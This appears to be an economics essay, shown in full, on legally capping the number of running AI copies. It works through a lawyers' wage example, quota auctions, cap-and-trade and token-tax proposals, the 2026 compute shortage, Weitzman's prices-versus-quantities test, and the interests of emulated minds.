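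The human lawyers earn $10 an hour, ten times what they would earn without a cap but only a fifth of what they earned before AI. The cap would also protect some jobs more than others. If companies can use their quota for any kind of work, they will assign copies to the work whose price is furthest above the cost of hardware. Programmers and lawyers would compete with the copies first, while people in poorly paid office jobs might face little competition from them.

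### Sharing out the quota

If the government auctions the right to run four million copies, companies will bid up to $9 an hour for each one. The government collects $36 million an hour and can spend it on the people who lost income. However, a finance ministry might want a looser cap than lawyers do, because auction revenue in this example peaks at about $37 million an hour with six million copies, when human lawyers earn only about $7 an hour.

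If the government gives the quota to existing companies for free, clients still pay $10. A company that uses its quota gives up the chance to sell it for $9, so it has no reason to charge less. The companies keep the $36 million. The government could recover much of this later through a tax, because taxing a rent doesn't discourage the activity that produces it (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). A 90% tax on the $9 would leave a company 90 cents an hour for each copy, so it would still run all the copies it was allowed.

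The public could also hold the quota. If each human lawyer received the right to run four copies and rented it out, they would earn $36 an hour in rent on top of the $10 wage, for a total of $46, close to the original $50. If the total rent were instead split among 100 million citizens, each would get 36 cents an hour.

The closest published proposal is *AI Cap-and-Trade*, a trading scheme for inference. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) designed it to reduce emissions and help smaller companies that use computing efficiently, rather than to limit AI labour. Each large AI company would receive free annual allowances, measured in units of power, for running models for consumers. It could sell unused allowances or save them for later years. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi consider a limit on all computing too harsh on research.

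They describe two ways to hand out free allowances. Grandfathering gives each company allowances for a fraction of its past use, so a company that used 100 megawatts might receive allowances for 90. Benchmarking, which they prefer, multiplies a company's output by a standard for efficient production and by a factor that can reward or penalise the company. They chose free allowances partly to prevent "AI leakage", in which companies move abroad to avoid the cost. But they measure output by the number of operations a company performs, so a company that doubles its operations will in time receive about twice the allowance. The scheme would reward efficiency without fixing the total, so the number of copies could keep growing.

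Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company in their model uses less computing under the scheme. The company gains from more operations at a diminishing rate, set by k, and pays a cost a for each one. Without the scheme it performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations. If allowances trade at a price b per operation, it performs (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k and a both equal to 1 and b equal to 3, its computing falls by half. The number of free allowances doesn't appear in either formula, so in this model it affects how rich the company is but not how much computing it does. The result also depends on b being fixed, which makes the scheme work like a tax, whereas under a real cap the regulator would fix the total and the market would set the price.

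### What happened in the shortage of 2026

In early 2026, AI companies wanted more computing power than they could get. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and capacity about 3.4-fold. If both rates held for a year, demand would nearly triple relative to capacity. The real gap was probably smaller, because the demand figures mix tokens from cheap models with tokens from expensive ones. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% between the start of the year and May.

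AI companies responded mainly by rationing. In late March, some of the heaviest users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant, Codex, was growing quickly.

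Lennart Heim, lead author of *Governing Through the Cloud*, told the magazine that flat-rate subscriptions suit AI badly, because someone who uses it ten times as much costs the company roughly ten times as much. He thought companies preferred usage limits to higher prices so that everybody could have some access. He also said companies steer people to smaller models by default.

Companies with enough money could still get chips. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI suggested the price might include a large premium, in which case xAI was collecting a scarcity rent from another AI developer.

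The shortage had begun to ease by the end of November. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that rents for Nvidia's B200 chips rose 48% from late August but had fallen about 9% since early November. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, roughly what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply", and brokers told its publisher, The Information, that some AI developers may have rented more servers than they need.

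High rents during a shortage encourage companies to build more chips and data centres, which eventually brings rents down. A legal cap would prevent this, because companies could not legally add supply beyond it. If clients' spending in the lawyers' example doubled to $100 million an hour, a cap of four million copies would raise the price of legal work to $20 and the rent to $19. Both would stay there until spending fell or the government loosened the cap.

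High rents would still attract illegal supply. China's AI companies face a legal limit of this kind because of American export controls, and whoever can still deliver chips to them earns a premium. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million.

The shortage is good evidence of how companies ration AI but poor evidence of how a limit would affect wages. The world's chips could run several times as many copies at the end of the year as at the start, so human workers faced growing competition from AI throughout.

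### Fewer copies, but stronger ones

A cap on the number of copies makes each permitted copy valuable, so companies will want each one to do as much work as possible. Suppose an ordinary model costs $1 an hour to run and does the work of one lawyer, while a stronger model costs $5 an hour and does the work of three. Without a cap, companies would choose the ordinary model, because the stronger one costs $1.67 for each lawyer's work. If they also have to pay $9 an hour for the right to run each copy, the ordinary model costs $10 for one lawyer's work, while the stronger one costs $14 for three, or $4.67 each. The stronger model is cheaper for the same work whenever that right costs more than $1 an hour.

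All four million copies would then be strong ones, doing the work of 12 million lawyers. Together with the million human lawyers, they would push the price of an hour's work down to $3.85. Nobody would have broken the cap, yet human lawyers would earn less than half what the government intended. Making the ordinary copies three times as fast would have the same effect.

A limit on copies could make AI less safe. Supervisors would have fewer agents to watch, but each would be more capable, and its work might be harder to check. Developers would also have more reason to build stronger models, because that would be the only way to get more work from a fixed quota. If the cap exempted training, as Bornstein and Bedi's scheme does, companies could develop those models on the chips the cap left idle.

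A limit on computing power has nearly the opposite effect to a limit on copies, because it encourages companies to use smaller or more efficient models. When chips were scarce in 2026, companies moved ordinary users to smaller models. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American chip controls similarly pushed DeepSeek towards more efficient designs. Better efficiency weakens a limit on computing power, but the limit favours a stronger model only if that model does more work for the same amount of computing. This is a good reason to limit computing power instead of counting copies.

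### A cap or a tax

A government could instead tax every copy and let companies run as many as they liked. In the lawyers' example, a tax of $9 an hour would raise the cost of a copy to $10 an hour. Companies would stop at four million copies, and the government would collect $36 million an hour, the same as if it had auctioned a cap of four million.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that, in general, setting the right price and setting the right quantity lead to the same result when the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. The choice matters only when the regulator is unsure of them. The table compares the two policies when the government expects clients to spend $50 million an hour and is wrong.

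| Clients' spending per hour | Price with a cap of 4 million | Copies with a $9 tax | Price with a $9 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $5 | 1.5 million | $10 |
| $50 million | $10 | 4 million | $10 |
| $100 million | $20 | 9 million | $10 |

The cap fixes the number of copies and lets the price of legal work vary, while the tax does the reverse. The tax is better for keeping lawyers' pay steady, but the cap is safer if the danger comes from the number of copies.

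Weitzman derived a test for choosing between setting a price and setting a quantity. The expected advantage of a price is σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²), where σ² measures the uncertainty about marginal cost, and B″ and C″ are the slopes of marginal benefit and marginal cost. B″ is normally negative and C″ positive, so a quantity is better when marginal benefit changes more steeply than marginal cost. For AI, the benefit of a limit is the harm it prevents and its cost is the work it prevents. A cap is therefore better than a price if, as copies are added, the harm from each additional copy rises faster than the value of its work falls.

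That could be true of copies that do AI research, if enough of them could set off very rapid progress. It is less likely to be true of copies that answer customers' calls, because the ten-millionth probably does about as much harm as the nine-millionth. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might be efficient, but too few planes would be a disaster, so it is better to order the right number.

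He also points out that practical matters can decide the choice, since it may be hard to measure how much pollution a mine releases but easy to check whether it has installed the required equipment. Similarly, taxing inference requires counting everything companies run, whereas an inspector may only need to check whether a chip has a licence.

Letting companies trade quota could weaken a cap meant for safety. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis and finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A copy that translates manuals poses less risk than one that designs new AI models, but each would use one unit of quota. If a translation company sold its quota to an AI laboratory, the number of copies would stay the same while the risk increased. A regulator could prevent this by setting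 separate quotas for different uses. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused quota, but the regulator would have to forbid this too, because a company could save for a year and then run a huge number of copies at once.

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage tax on token sales. Cloud companies would collect it, and the money would go to the country where customers use the tokens, even if the servers are elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing tokens that people buy for their own use but exempting businesses, because taxing what companies use to produce goods distorts production. They think taxes on chips would discourage investment as long as people still own and consume most of what the economy produces, but could become important if AI systems came to control much of the economy's capital.

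A business exemption would defeat the purpose of a copy cap, since most copies that compete with human workers would work for businesses. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that a token tax with this exemption is an ordinary sales tax on AI services. He calls a ban on data centres an extreme tax on the stock of computing power.

Korinek and Lockwood describe one reason to tax business use. Earlier work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz found that taxing technology that replaces workers can encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead. Such a tax stops working once human labour has lost most of its value. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that governments should start taxing AI when office workers and other "cognitive" workers begin to consider switching to manual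 jobs. Both results favour acting before wages collapse. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, add that an AI tax shouldn't be seen only as a way to correct harms.

The tax rates in these debates are too low to limit the number of copies much. Irwin and colleagues use a 10% token tax as an example. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second at $10 per million tokens produces $1.26 worth of text an hour, so the tax would add about 13 cents an hour. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres. At the rates measured for GB300 chips, that would add less than a fifth of a cent an hour for each coding agent. By comparison, keeping the price of legal work at $10 took a tax of nine times the cost of the hardware.

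### Lost benefits, concentrated power and rival countries

The most direct objection to a cap is that it prevents useful work. In the lawyers' example, clients buy five million hours of legal work under a cap of four million copies and 50 million hours without a cap. The first of the extra 45 million hours is worth almost $10 to a client and the last only $1, and together they are worth about $115 million. Producing them would take $45 million of hardware, so the cap costs society about $70 million every hour. In medicine or science, a cap could prevent treatments that would have saved lives.

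Hanson made a general version of this argument in 1994. He expected copying to increase total wealth even as wages fell, so it would be possible to make almost everyone better off. If the government removed the cap in the example, clients would gain $115 million an hour, while lawyers and quota holders would lose $45 million. Clients could compensate them in full and still gain $70 million an hour. But Hanson conceded that political systems often fail to make such deals. Human lawyers who doubt that anyone would compensate them have good reason to prefer the cap.

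A second objection is that a cap gives too much power to whoever controls the quota. Companies that receive quota for free can use the income from it to lobby for a tighter cap, and new companies may have to buy quota from their competitors. Officials who allocate quota could reward allies, refuse opponents, or exempt the police and the army. An auction with published rules would reduce favouritism. Limiting each company to 10% of the quota would ensure at least ten holders.

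AI labour could become concentrated even without a cap, because the companies with the most chips can run the most copies. Bornstein and Bedi already describe the market for the best models as an oligopoly, and hope small companies could raise money by selling spare allowances. If the main worry is one company controlling a vast AI workforce, a limit on each company's share would address it more directly than a national total, and would allow more useful work to be done.

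Countries that stayed outside the cap would also gain. If two countries could run equal numbers of agents and one froze its total while the other's kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the second would have 21 times as many after two years. Its companies could also sell finished contracts, designs and software to customers in the first country, so workers there would still compete with AI. Tariffs could block some of this trade but wouldn't reduce the second country's military advantage. Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge the view that AI development must go unimpeded for national security. A token tax like the one Irwin and colleagues propose would be easier for one country to adopt alone, because customers there would pay it even when the servers were abroad.

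### When the copies matter for their own sake

The analysis so far treats the copies as tools, but emulated people would have interests of their own, and some AI systems might too. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) set out tentative principles for a world shared with such minds. They think accurate emulations of human brains would be conscious, but that it isn't obvious whether current or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree.

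They argue that society would have to regulate how AI systems reproduce, for three reasons. If someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a country must regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. A universal basic income would also need limits on reproduction, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2004. And companies or states that create minds for profit may lack the sympathy parents usually feel for their children, so the law would have to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have good enough lives.

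These reasons could call for very different limits. A cap of four million copies keeps human lawyers' pay at $10 in the example, but if the copies could vote, they would outnumber the human lawyers four to one. Bostrom and Shulman think that digital and biological minds with the same moral status could still live under different rules on reproduction, because digital minds are much easier to copy. They also suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced minds, to reduce the incentive to make them.

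They don't think consent would be enough to protect the copies. An unusually compliant mind could agree to be copied repeatedly until its copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass". To prevent abuse, society would need to know what was happening on any computer that could hold such minds, including privately owned ones. Digital inspectors could check private machines and then erase what they had seen, much like the inspection teams that Shulman described in 2010.

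Bostrom and Shulman, however, write that superintelligent digital minds should exist, thrive and play a major part in shaping the future. Hanson argued that emulations who choose to make many copies of themselves show that they prefer many poorer copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of having children. On these views, preventing a good life is a loss, and a cap should be no tighter than its purpose requires. Bostrom and Shulman also prefer rules that many countries adopt together to strict rules in a single country.

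If AI models had moral claims, that would also change what a cap should count. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, while running it once at double speed produces the same amount as a single normal run in half the time. If so, replacing ten copies with one that runs ten times as fast would leave the experience per hour roughly unchanged. A government that wanted to limit possible suffering would therefore need to limit total computation or improve the conditions in which the minds live.

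Who holds the quota would matter even more for emulations than for AI tools. An emulated lawyer who earns $10 an hour and pays $1 of it for hardware keeps $9 if she owns the right to run. If she has to buy that right at auction, competition pushes its price up to $9, or slightly less if she insists on some minimum income, which leaves her about as poor as she would be without a cap. Hanson noticed a similar problem with taxing copies, which would take money from poor emulations and give it to relatively rich people. A cap meant to protect emulations from poverty would therefore have to give each of them a permanent right to run that nobody else could own.

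A limit on copies of emulated people would have to apply before a new copy was made. Switching off excess copies of an AI tool means lost work, but doing the same to an emulated person could mean death, or an indefinite pause if someone kept a saved copy. If a regulator later needed to reduce total computing, it could slow down every emulation equally so that nobody had to stop.
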